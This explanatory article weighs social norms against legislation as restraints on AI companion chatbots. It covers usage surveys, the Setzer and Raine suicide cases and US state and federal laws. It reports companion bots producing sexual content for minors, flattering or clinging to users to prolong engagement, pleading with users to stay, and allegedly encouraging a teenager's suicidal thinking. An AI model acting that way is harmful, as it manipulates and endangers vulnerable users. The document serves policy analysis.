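# Social norms and laws as ways to restrain harmful AI companionship

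## What AI companions are and the two kinds of restraint

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies sell some chatbots for this purpose, including Replika, Nomi and Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented or borrowed characters. People also form these relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which then count as companions too.

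Critics blame AI companions for several kinds of harm, above all to young users. People who agree that some uses are harmful disagree about how to restrain them. Some would rely on social norms, the pressure of other people's approval and disapproval. Others want laws. Still others think adults should be free to choose whatever companions they like.

### How a chatbot becomes a companion

The language model underneath a companion retains no information from one conversation to the next, so the app stores earlier messages, or short notes on them, and adds the relevant ones to the text that the model processes before each reply. For example, a stored note about a job interview on Thursday lets the companion ask on Friday how it went.

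A persona works much the same way. A written description of a name, a temperament and a manner of speaking comes before every conversation, so the same character seems to appear each time. Developers write many of these descriptions, and users write their own. Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 1,000 American companion users in May 2026. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 28% had given their bot instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had named it.

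AI companions are also always available. Friends sleep, go to work and get bored, while a companion answers at any hour, night after night. One respondent in the Elon survey liked that "there's always somebody there that wants to talk". Memory makes users less likely to switch products, because they would have to start again with a companion that has no record of them.

### How many people have one

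Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on what the pollster counts. Elon University's headline figure is 27% of US adults who use the internet. According to the tables to *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), this includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, personal advice, company when lonely, talking about feelings, role-play, or romantic chat.

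Entertainment accounts for much of that 27%. Two-thirds of the group selected it, compared with 20% for loneliness and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of all internet-using adults. Nearly half the group (45%) called AI just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. So 27% looks more like an upper limit than an estimate of how many adults have an ongoing relationship with a chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults a narrower question in February 2026. One in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship.

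The Elon tables also support including general chatbots in the definition. When asked which bot they used most, 54% of companion users named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI. A law or taboo aimed only at apps sold as companions would not cover the main chatbot of most people in that sample.

The newest figure for young people comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 teenagers and young adults, aged 15 to 22, in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% of them had used AI as a companion.

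Figures for American minors vary more. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed over 5,500 middle and high school students up to April 2026. More than one in ten talked to AI for companionship, and nearly three in five had used it when sad, stressed or lonely. By October, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a figure of nearly two-thirds from the foundation's survey, which combined companionship and use under stress. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all children that age.

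Two surveys from 2025 differ even more. In the spring, Common Sense Media (2025) found that nearly three in four teens had used AI companions. In the autumn, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 16% of teens had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The definition that Robb, a Common Sense researcher, gave the teens explains part of the gap. It excluded homework helpers but included chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind". When Common Sense Media (2025) asked only about social interaction and relationships, the share fell to 33%.

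Over a tenth of American teenagers seem to use a chatbot specifically for company, and around a third seem to talk to one about their feelings or problems.

### The alleged harms, and two deaths

Critics make six main charges. The percentages below are based on impressions that Elon's companion users reported, so they show how common a worry or experience is but do not measure harm.

- Users may become emotionally dependent, so that a companion's absence distresses them or other relationships and duties give way to it; 24% would miss theirs "a lot".
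- Time with a bot may replace time with people, though only 6% felt that theirs had ever discouraged them from talking to others.
- Sexual content may reach minors: in Common Sense Media's risk assessment, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika all produced it easily.
- A companion may fail a user in a crisis, and The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which more than half of 1,200 prompts to ChatGPT drew harmful content.
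- Companies that profit from long conversations have a reason to build bots that flatter and cling, and 27% felt that theirs at times wanted to keep them talking.
- People hand a company their secrets: 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, while only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private.

Two deaths brought these charges to legislatures. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after extensive conversations with Character.AI bots, some of them sexually explicit, as Futurism reported. His mother sued Character.AI and Google. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his confidant and encouraged his suicidal thinking. Parents of both boys testified before a US Senate subcommittee that September. Because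 Raine had used a general assistant rather than an app built around characters, it was hard for lawmakers to treat the problem as limited to niche products.

The companies also reacted. OpenAI announced parental controls and age restrictions, and Character.AI stopped letting teenagers hold back-and-forth conversations with its characters, according to Egypt Independent. Both were company policies, which are limits a developer sets on its own product without a law requiring them. But both companies were facing lawsuits at the time, so the changes were probably not purely voluntary.

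### Norms, laws and what lies between

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), argued that four things constrain what people do: law, norms, markets and architecture. In the case of smoking, one of his examples, the law forbids sales to minors. Norms keep a passenger from smoking in a friend's car without asking. Price limits how much a smoker buys, and physical features of the cigarette, such as a strong smell, limit where anyone can smoke it.

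For a companion, the architecture is the software, which determines what the model refuses to write, how long a session can run, and whether the app asks for proof of age. Lessig also pointed out that law often works through the other three constraints. A legislature can tax a product, fund a campaign against it, or order its maker to build it differently. The last option is unusually powerful for AI companions because the maker's software handles every message, except where someone runs an open model on their own computer. Norms can also work through architecture, since a developer may rewrite the software without a legal requirement if it fears for its reputation or its engineers object to a feature.

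A formal rule is a requirement that a legislature, regulator or court sets and backs with penalties. For social norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) sets four conditions in *The Rules We Live By*. Enough people must know that the rule exists and which situations it covers. They must expect enough others to follow it. They must also believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. Their willingness to comply must depend on those expectations.

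That last condition separates norms from habits and private convictions. *Diagnosing Norms* (Bicchieri, 2017) gives the example of people putting up umbrellas in the rain, which they do whatever their neighbours do. It also cites research in which people's beliefs about what others approve of predict behaviour better than their own opinions do.

Applying this to companions raises two difficulties. First, a norm against having an AI girlfriend can hold in a group only while its members think that the others don't have one and would think less of anyone who did. News that a third of young people have used an AI companion weakens the first belief, whatever it does to the second. Second, some people may use companions as they use umbrellas, regardless of what anyone else does or thinks. If someone opens the app because the house is silent at midnight, a campaign to change her beliefs about other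 people may have little effect. The usage surveys don't measure how many users are like that.

| | Social norm | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Nobody in particular; families, friends, professions and user forums build it up by what they do and approve | A legislature, regulator or court |
| Whom it binds | Chiefly the user; the company only through its staff, customers and reputation | Chiefly the company |
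| Who notices a breach | People close enough to the user to see it or hear of it | Regulators, litigants and auditors, with access to company records |
| What the penalty is | Gossip, open censure, exclusion | Fines, damages, orders to change or withdraw a product |
| How fast it changes | Unpredictably: quickly when expectations tip, otherwise very slowly | Slowly until it passes, then on a fixed date |

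Some restraints are hard to place in this table. Professional codes, the standards that psychologists or engineers set for themselves, are written down like laws but come from peers. Companies enforce their policies on users through software and can drop those policies overnight.

The third row may matter most, because a norm works only when other people can see the behaviour, and few people see companion use. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a national study of people aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had used chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those who sought mental health advice this way, 63% had told no one. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of teens use chatbots, while only about half of parents say that their teen does. Common Sense Media found that when a chatbot showed children something they felt was not all right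 for their age, only a third told a trusted adult. The company usually has the whole conversation on its servers, and a regulator, unlike a neighbour, can demand access to those records. Users who care about privacy may well prefer norms for that reason.

Norms about AI companions have hardly had time to form. In Rainie and Husser's tables, a third of companion users had been using AI for less than a year, and nearly half for one to two years.

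### The same levers on two different people

Two invented users serve as examples here. The first is a 58-year-old woman, kept at home by illness, who talks every evening to a ChatGPT persona she has named. She resembles a respondent in the Elon survey who was isolated by poor health and wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." The second is a 15-year-old boy who uses a chatbot for homework and, after bad days at school, talks late into the night with a character on a companion app.

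The woman hears disapproval from very few people. If her sister calls the habit pathetic, the woman may stop mentioning it and carry on, with one less person to be frank with. The boy is surrounded by people whose opinions matter to him, but they may not influence him the way adults would like. If his classmates find AI friends embarrassing, he may quit or hide it. If they have them too, their example makes it acceptable to him; the 15-year-old Texan whom NPR interviewed said that he and his friends all turn to chatbots when stressed. The boy's parents can also set a house rule and take his phone away at ten if they know about the habit, whereas nobody can do that to the woman.

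Price also affects them differently. A monthly subscription may stop a boy with no bank card, while the woman may pay for it out of a disability benefit and cut back on something else.

The legislature could set an age limit, which would bind the company. If it worked, it would keep the boy off the companion app, though perhaps not off the general chatbot he needs for school. It would not protect the woman, and it might require her to send an identity document to the company that already has her private conversations. A disclosure rule would make the bot remind users that it is a machine, which the woman has known from the start and the boy very likely knows too. But he may not know how far to trust it. Only 35% of the children in Common Sense Media's survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

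A ban on romantic or clinging personas would take from the boy something few adults think he should have had. The same ban could change overnight the character the woman has talked to for two years. If either of them writes about suicide, a crisis protocol (a set procedure for responding to such messages) can put a helpline number on the screen. The company could also alert one of the boy's parents, but the woman may have no one for it to contact, leaving only the helpline and whatever the companion writes next.

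## The case for relying on social norms

Several writers want to rely heavily on disapproval, alongside professional standards and shared custom, to restrain AI companions, although disapproval looks weak in the two cases just described. The position set out below combines arguments from people who disagree with one another, and none of them defends all of it.

The media scholar Nathan Schneider defends social norms most directly, in *A case for AI taboos*. He describes heavy AI users who can recite the dangers and believe they are avoiding them, though everyone around them can see they aren't. More information won't help such people, but Schneider thinks a taboo might, because it rules out an act for everyone, including those who are sure they can handle it. His main comparison is with religions that feared idolatry and banned statues, even ones that nobody worshipped. He tentatively suggests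 a taboo on giving chatbots personlike names.

### Norms for users and norms for makers

A norm can be aimed at the people who use AI companions or the people who build them. In *You should break up with your AI boyfriend*, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, advises users to "end it" and doesn't ask for a law. The MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle addresses makers in a Harvard Gazette interview, *My Chatbot Is My Boyfriend. What’s the Harm?* (2026), where she calls the use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots" because there is no "I" behind the word. The essayist Jeannette Cooperman writes in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that she would like to slap the people who allow chatbots to use the first person.

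Other norms for makers are narrower, such as "do not build one that begs people to stay". *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025), written by some sixty philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and AI researchers, says companies should avoid fostering excessive dependence and manipulating users' emotions for engagement or money. Munn and Weijers, whose work is discussed in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), hold companies responsible for safeguarding the friendships their products make possible, above all by not ending them unilaterally. But Turkle thinks the friendship is a deceit, and a company that took her advice might have to end relationships that Munn and Weijers want it to protect. So even people who would rely on makers' consciences don't agree on what the norm should be.

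### Private conduct

The first argument for norms concerns the limits of the state.

1. A liberal state should not punish adults for private conduct that harms nobody else.
2. An adult's relationship with a chatbot is usually conduct of that kind.
3. Some of these relationships are still bad for the user's life or character.
4. So other people, and not the state, should discourage them.

Cost is another reason to rely on social norms. In *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, the judge Richard Posner and the economist Eric Rasmusen note that a rule, such as one against bad table manners, can be desirable but not worth the state's trouble.

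Two essays try to show that these relationships can be bad even when nobody else suffers. Isaac Shur, a doctoral student in philosophy, wrote *Should Men Be Ashamed of Their AI Girlfriends?* for the American Philosophical Association's blog in April 2026. An AI girlfriend rarely refuses anything and has no needs of her own. Shur argues that a man who could have a relationship with a woman but prefers something he can control reveals a wish to treat women as objects, and that this wish is shameful however polite the role-play. The inference from chatbots to women is weak, because a man may enjoy an obliging character without wanting obliging women, and Shur gives no evidence that the preference carries over.

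In *There are serious ethical implications to sexualising AI chatbots*, a 2025 essay for the British magazine The Skeptic, the ethicist Aaron Rabinowitz argues that sexualised relationships with chatbots are probably harmful whether or not the chatbots can feel. If the chatbot feels nothing, a partner designed to submit is likely to encourage bad habits in the user. If it does feel, the user has groomed a being to serve him, and rents it from a company that can delete it at any moment. Rabinowitz thinks current chatbots are almost certainly not sentient, so his case rests mainly on the claim about habits. He supports that claim with early research, which he warns is easy to cherry-pick, and "longstanding folk wisdom". He wants to help people see that the relationships are bad, but he does not reject regulation.

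Even if both essays are right, the liberal argument justifies only something milder than a campaign of shame. John Stuart Mill applied his harm principle to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties. He thought people were free to avoid someone whose conduct they disliked and to warn their friends about him, but not to punish him for faults that concerned only himself.

The argument also gives makers no protection. Selling a companion to millions of strangers is commerce, and liberal states regulate products all the time.

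### Speed

Another argument starts from the pace of the technology.

1. Companion products change within months.
2. Legislatures take years to pass a law, and a bad one can survive for decades.
3. Customs can change quickly, and nobody has to vote on them.
4. So norms are more likely to fit the products that people are actually using.

*Shaping New Norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2023) gives an example of a hasty law. From 1865, Britain required someone to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle with a red flag, and the rule lasted 31 years. Social norms can change quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of smoking in public without asking, which became unacceptable rather suddenly.

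Baronchelli, however, does not think norms will keep up, because he expects AI to change faster than norms usually form. In the models and experiments he reviews, rival customs can compete for a long time before one suddenly prevails, and it is not necessarily the best one. In one set of experiments, a committed minority of about a quarter of the group was enough to overturn an established convention. No one can deliberately amend a norm the way a legislature amends a statute. Norms may also change in ways that critics of AI companionship would not want. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI partners, raises the possibility that companions will change what people expect of relationships, including how available a partner should be.

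The argument for norms is stronger when applied to makers. A company can change a model's instructions in days, and a profession can issue guidance in months. Baronchelli notes that leading scientific publishers quickly ruled that ChatGPT could not be an author. He also warns that institutions tend to copy whoever moved first or has the most prestige, so everyone could end up adopting one big developer's quick rule even if it isn't a good one.

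### Identity checks and vague duties

A third argument is about the damage that laws do to people they were not meant for.

1. To keep minors away from companions, a company has to establish the age of its adult users too.
2. To obey a vaguely worded duty, it has to guess what a court will forbid, and it will restrict too much to be safe.
3. A norm requires neither.
4. So norms cost bystanders less privacy and less freedom to speak.

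Much of the material for the first two steps comes from *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, published in May 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF criticises a Minnesota bill that would bar minors from recreational chatbots, a ban teenagers could evade with a VPN or their parents' details. It also criticises a North Carolina bill that would impose a "duty of loyalty" on platforms. Existing case law does not define that duty, and ITIF thinks companies might respond by making companions harder for everyone to use.

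But ITIF does not recommend stigma. It values companions as a "safe forum" where people can try out sides of themselves that they hide elsewhere, which is nearly the opposite of wanting users to feel ashamed. It also accepts narrower laws, such as those requiring disclosure that the companion is a machine or limiting gambling-like rewards. Someone could agree with everything it says about Minnesota and North Carolina and still prefer a well-drafted statute to a taboo.

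Relying on norms also protects privacy less than it seems to. A norm against having an AI partner works only if relatives, friends or colleagues find out about the partner, and some users might rather show a passport to a company. Identity checks mostly don't matter for restraints on the makers, because a company doesn't need to know users' ages to stop its bot from pleading with them to stay, whether it does so voluntarily or because a law requires it. The remaining drawback of a law is that it would have to define "pleading".

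### Telling a harmful relationship from a harmless one

The last argument, and to my mind the most appealing on its face, is about judgement.

1. The same use of a chatbot can be harmful for one person and harmless for another, depending on the motive and on what it displaces.
2. A law has to sort cases by features that an official can check, such as whether a company markets its bot as romantic.
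3. People who know the user can take the rest into account.
4. So informal judgement will hit the wrong target less often.

A current example of a badly placed legal line is the ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s that the British government announced in June 2026. In *Intimate Functionality*, Andrew McStay (2026) objects that teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT, and treat it as a confidant rather than a lover.

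Earp and colleagues argue that context matters because people expect different things of different relationships along four dimensions: care, transaction (fair exchange), hierarchy and mating. Friends should care for each other without keeping track of favours, for instance, while a boss may give orders but not make sexual remarks. They imagine a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot declines to discuss personal matters and suggests looking elsewhere for help. That reply would seem badly wrong from a wellness app but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. They criticise rules that ignore such differences but still want flexible regulation, and they think age limits may be necessary for relationships between AI and young children.

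Nobody yet knows what people expect of AI companions. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) propose asking people how far an AI friend, partner or assistant should serve each of the four functions. They would then test whether the answers predict how other people judge particular acts, such as a companion teasing a user who is sad. For relationships between humans, such ratings predicted moral judgements better than kinship or closeness did.

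Shur shows what careful informal judgement might look like. He writes that lonely men deserve "sympathy and social work rather than shame". Women with AI boyfriends often report that they are retreating from men who treated them badly, so he gives the worry about objectification less weight in their case, but still some. He doesn't discuss gay men with AI boyfriends, who fit neither account. A stranger who hears only that someone has an AI partner can't apply any of these distinctions. The online reactions that Rabinowitz describes are much cruder, with jokes about the "skill issues" of men attached to chatbots.

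This also conflicts with Schneider's view of taboos. His taboos allow no exceptions for people who feel in control, which is why they protect those who misjudge their own weakness. A norm that excuses harmless cases encourages every user to claim that theirs is harmless. It is difficult to see how one norm could both allow fine judgement and protect against self-deception.

### Whether such a norm can form

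On Bicchieri's account, a norm rests on shared expectations, and enforcing it requires witnesses willing to punish a breach. In *The origin, development, and regulation of norms*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams traces norms to the desire for esteem. People can think less of someone without giving anything up, so this punishment is easy to impose. But they have to know about the conduct first, and McAdams concludes that legal protection of privacy impedes norms.

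The main objection to relying on norms to restrain users is that so few of them are seen with their AI companions. Privacy makes legal restrictions on this use seem intrusive, but it also keeps neighbours from knowing about it.

People also have no settled idea of what is acceptable in AI companionship, which *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), a study of companion users, calls a "normative vacuum". Participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) found AI romance increasingly visible but still stigmatised in most offline settings. People who keep quiet about a subject can also misjudge each other's views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which all the landlords interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would.

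One reply is that a norm can restrain people even when nobody is watching, if they have internalised it and feel guilty about breaking it. Several participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* already worried that their attachment was shameful or unhealthy. Evidence is needed to tell whether such worries lead people to stop using AI companions or only to hide their use.

Norms can restrain makers, clinicians and parents because other people can see what they do, even though users' behaviour is hidden. Anyone can open an account, say goodbye to the bot and check whether it begs them to stay. Clinicians work among colleagues and can lose their licences, and parents compare house rules with other parents. Norms therefore work best on the people around the user. However, the arguments about private conduct and identity checks give little reason to prefer norms to laws for makers. The case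 for norms is strongest for adult users, although norms influence them least reliably.

Makers also have a financial reason to resist social norms. McAdams concedes that losing esteem often matters extremely little compared with material incentives, and a company may earn more the longer its users stay. Disapproval can restrain it only through employees who might resign, customers who might leave or app stores that might remove the product. Baronchelli cites the European Union's code against online misinformation, which platforms could join or leave voluntarily. In May 2023, it was announced that Twitter would leave.

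## The case for legislation and the laws passed so far

People who want legislation point to the main weakness of norms: companies can often make money by ignoring them, whereas laws carry penalties. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists chatbot laws in fifteen American states as of August. California and New York have since passed stricter laws.

### Power, competition and consent

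Dissatisfied customers can usually switch to another company, but someone attached to an AI companion would have to start over with a new one. The company that sets the price also controls what the companion remembers, how it speaks and whether it remains available.

The legal scholar Clare Huntington looks to family law for guidance in *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law* (2025). Family law regulates some aspects of close relationships, partly because people who are close can hurt each other in ways that strangers can't. It sets a minimum age for marriage, lets courts protect one partner from another's abuse, and provides terms for separation.

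The comparison with family law has limits. Regulating AI relationships is easier to justify because one party is a business, whereas family law has to respect the freedom of two people. But several of the new statutes regulate what a companion may say, which family law rarely does for spouses.

Competition is a second reason for legislation. Suppose a developer that ends sessions after an hour loses 10% of its revenue if users who want more time can switch to apps without a limit, but only 2% if every app has the same limit. The developer might accept the 2% loss for its users' sake but still refuse to go first. A law that sets the limit for every developer solves this problem. Pollution rules rest on the same reasoning.

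This argument is weaker where some competitors escape the law, such as anyone running an open model at home. Compliance also costs small firms more relative to their size. The California Assembly's *SB 1119*, an analysis of a bill described below, records the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

Legislation is easiest to justify for children. An adult can decide that a companion is worth its risks, but the law generally doesn't leave such decisions to a 15-year-old, and a parent can't decide for the child without knowing that the companion exists. A child's inability to consent could justify either banning companions for children or giving parents the controls, and the laws passed so far differ on this point.

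### The precedent of social media

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, draws on the history of social media to argue for regulating AI companions before their business model is entrenched. In *Unwired* (2023), she described how people blamed themselves for the time they spent on screens and tried to cut back through willpower and house rules, when the products were designed to defeat both.

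Senator Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of the main federal bill, doubted that AI companies could be relied on to have a conscience, which a norm for makers requires. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he told a committee, in remarks published by his office.

The precedent supports acting early better than it supports any particular law. Writing for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, which were already ineffective for social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Bernstein's argument about the delay and Ambrose's about the remedies could both be right.

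In *AI Romantic Partners Will Harm Society If They Go Unregulated* (2023), the writer Roman Leventov had earlier called for regulation for a different reason. He argued that AI partners would draw people away from human relationships and so harm society as a whole. That concern is mostly about adults. The American laws that followed deal mainly with suicide, deception and minors, so they do little to address it.

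### New York's first law

New York enacted its first companion law in May 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text. To count as an AI companion, a system must be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

- remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
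- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters

The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so it might not cover ChatGPT, the most common companion in the Elon survey.

The operator has two duties, which protect adults as well as children. It must make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. These duties began on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

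Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $15,000 a day and go into a suicide prevention fund. A company that broke the law for a year would risk about $5.5 million in penalties, which a large developer could afford.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first companion chatbot law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect the following January. The text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as any system with human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. In *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong expect this wording to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

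The duty to disclose is weaker than New York's. An adult gets a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the bot was human. The 58-year-old woman in the earlier example, who named her ChatGPT persona herself, might never see one. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual suggestions.

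The law also requires operators to have a crisis protocol and publish it. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) that companies may have to monitor conversations and retain sensitive information about mental health to detect suicidal talk. It also notes that the law requires "evidence-based" methods of measurement but doesn't define them.

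Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets injured people sue. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at about the same time. It would have kept AI companions from minors unless the companions were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Hardly any developer could promise that of a language model, and Newsom feared the bill would amount to a ban. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 1064*, he promised to build on SB 243 the next year.

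### Adam's Law

The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, but the protections for children no longer depend on the company knowing that a user is a child. An operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone those protections.

Apps will mostly get a user's age from the phone. Another California law requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps, as Eichen and Leong explain. Where no such signal exists, as in many web browsers, the draft state regulations would accept facial estimation, identity documents or cryptographic proof, but not a user's own statement of their age.

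If an operator admits children, most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion it must assess the risks to children and reduce them. Unless a linked parent changes the settings, it must also:

- switch off memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway for users aged 16 and 17
- switch off push notifications
- end a session after one hour
- stop all companion chat after two hours a day

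Those limits stay in place for a child with no linked parent account. The crisis protocol is also stricter than before. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, if this doesn't endanger the child, or offer the child a direct connection to a helpline.

The law then lists fourteen kinds of conduct toward children that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. Some are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm or producing sexual material. Others are ways of making a child attached to the bot: simulating romantic interest, claiming to feel emotion, discouraging breaks, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, and encouraging the child to rely on the bot for emotional support.

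Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over breaches of the main safeguards, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Independent audits begin by 1 January 2029 and repeat every two years. Legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 243 before passing it. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from the new audits until 2032, which partly addresses the startups' complaint.

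One oddity of Adam's Law is that a company that shuts children out escapes nearly all of these duties. It only has to check ages and publish an account of how it does so. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he didn't want to ban the technology for young people, but excluding them may be the cheapest way for a company to comply with Adam's Law.

The second is a six-month gap. The repeal of SB 243's special rules for known minors takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules that replace them don't start until July. Going by the text of these two laws, California will not require the three-hour reminder or SB 243's safeguards against sexual material for minors during those months. The general crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

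### New York's twelve barred features

New York's second law regulates the bot's design more closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, saying that no company should sell children chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The state Assembly had passed it unanimously. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, cited the death of Adam Raine (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).

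The text in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That plainly includes ChatGPT. There are exemptions for customer service and for research or technical help, but only if the bot is unable to discuss anything else. For users under 18, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions
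- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- give personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when asked
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
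- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general prohibits by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
- put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
- produce sexually explicit material

A company can offer these features to adults only after checking their age by an approved method. It must provide more than one method, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information afterwards. If the woman with the ChatGPT persona lived in New York, she would have to pass this check to keep the persona as it is. A company could avoid the checks by removing the features for everyone in the state.

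The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, recover profits, and get a court order to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law also addresses the imbalance of power by voiding contract terms in which users sign away the company's liability.

The legislators dropped parts of an earlier draft. The January version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have barred chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" with minors, a use of the first person that Turkle objects to. It would also have let injured users sue for punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an amended draft's provision for private suits and urged the state to let its 2025 law work first. The final text does not provide for private suits.

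### Other American states

Most other states have stayed closer to the 2025 model of notices and crisis protocols. Gluck and Fryc's tracker shows that Washington, Connecticut and Georgia require a reminder every three hours, or every hour for minors, that the bot isn't human. Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require the reminder every three hours for all users. Maine requires a notice but sets no interval.

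Colorado also requires companies to estimate the age of people using any publicly available conversational AI service. Arizona's governor vetoed one bill. The tracker followed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and their definitions of "chatbot" vary widely, so a national company's product may count as a companion in one state but not in another.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on AI companions. The most restrictive proposal is the GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025. According to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither a human nor a professional. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose bots engage in sexual conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves.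 The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. It reached the Senate calendar on 11 May, the last action recorded in Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2025).

The House passed milder measures. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that members approved a package of child safety measures by a wide margin on 29 June. According to Gluck and Fryc, the chatbot provisions of the KIDS Act, which passed the House, include a notice every three hours. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

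Senators have also proposed two bills that would restrict children's use of chatbots less than the GUARD Act's ban on companions. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed in June and which focuses on child safety, privacy and parental control. In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed requiring parental safeguards and prohibiting romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

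Congress could still override the states' laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that, as late as 17 November, senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill.

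### China, Europe and Australia

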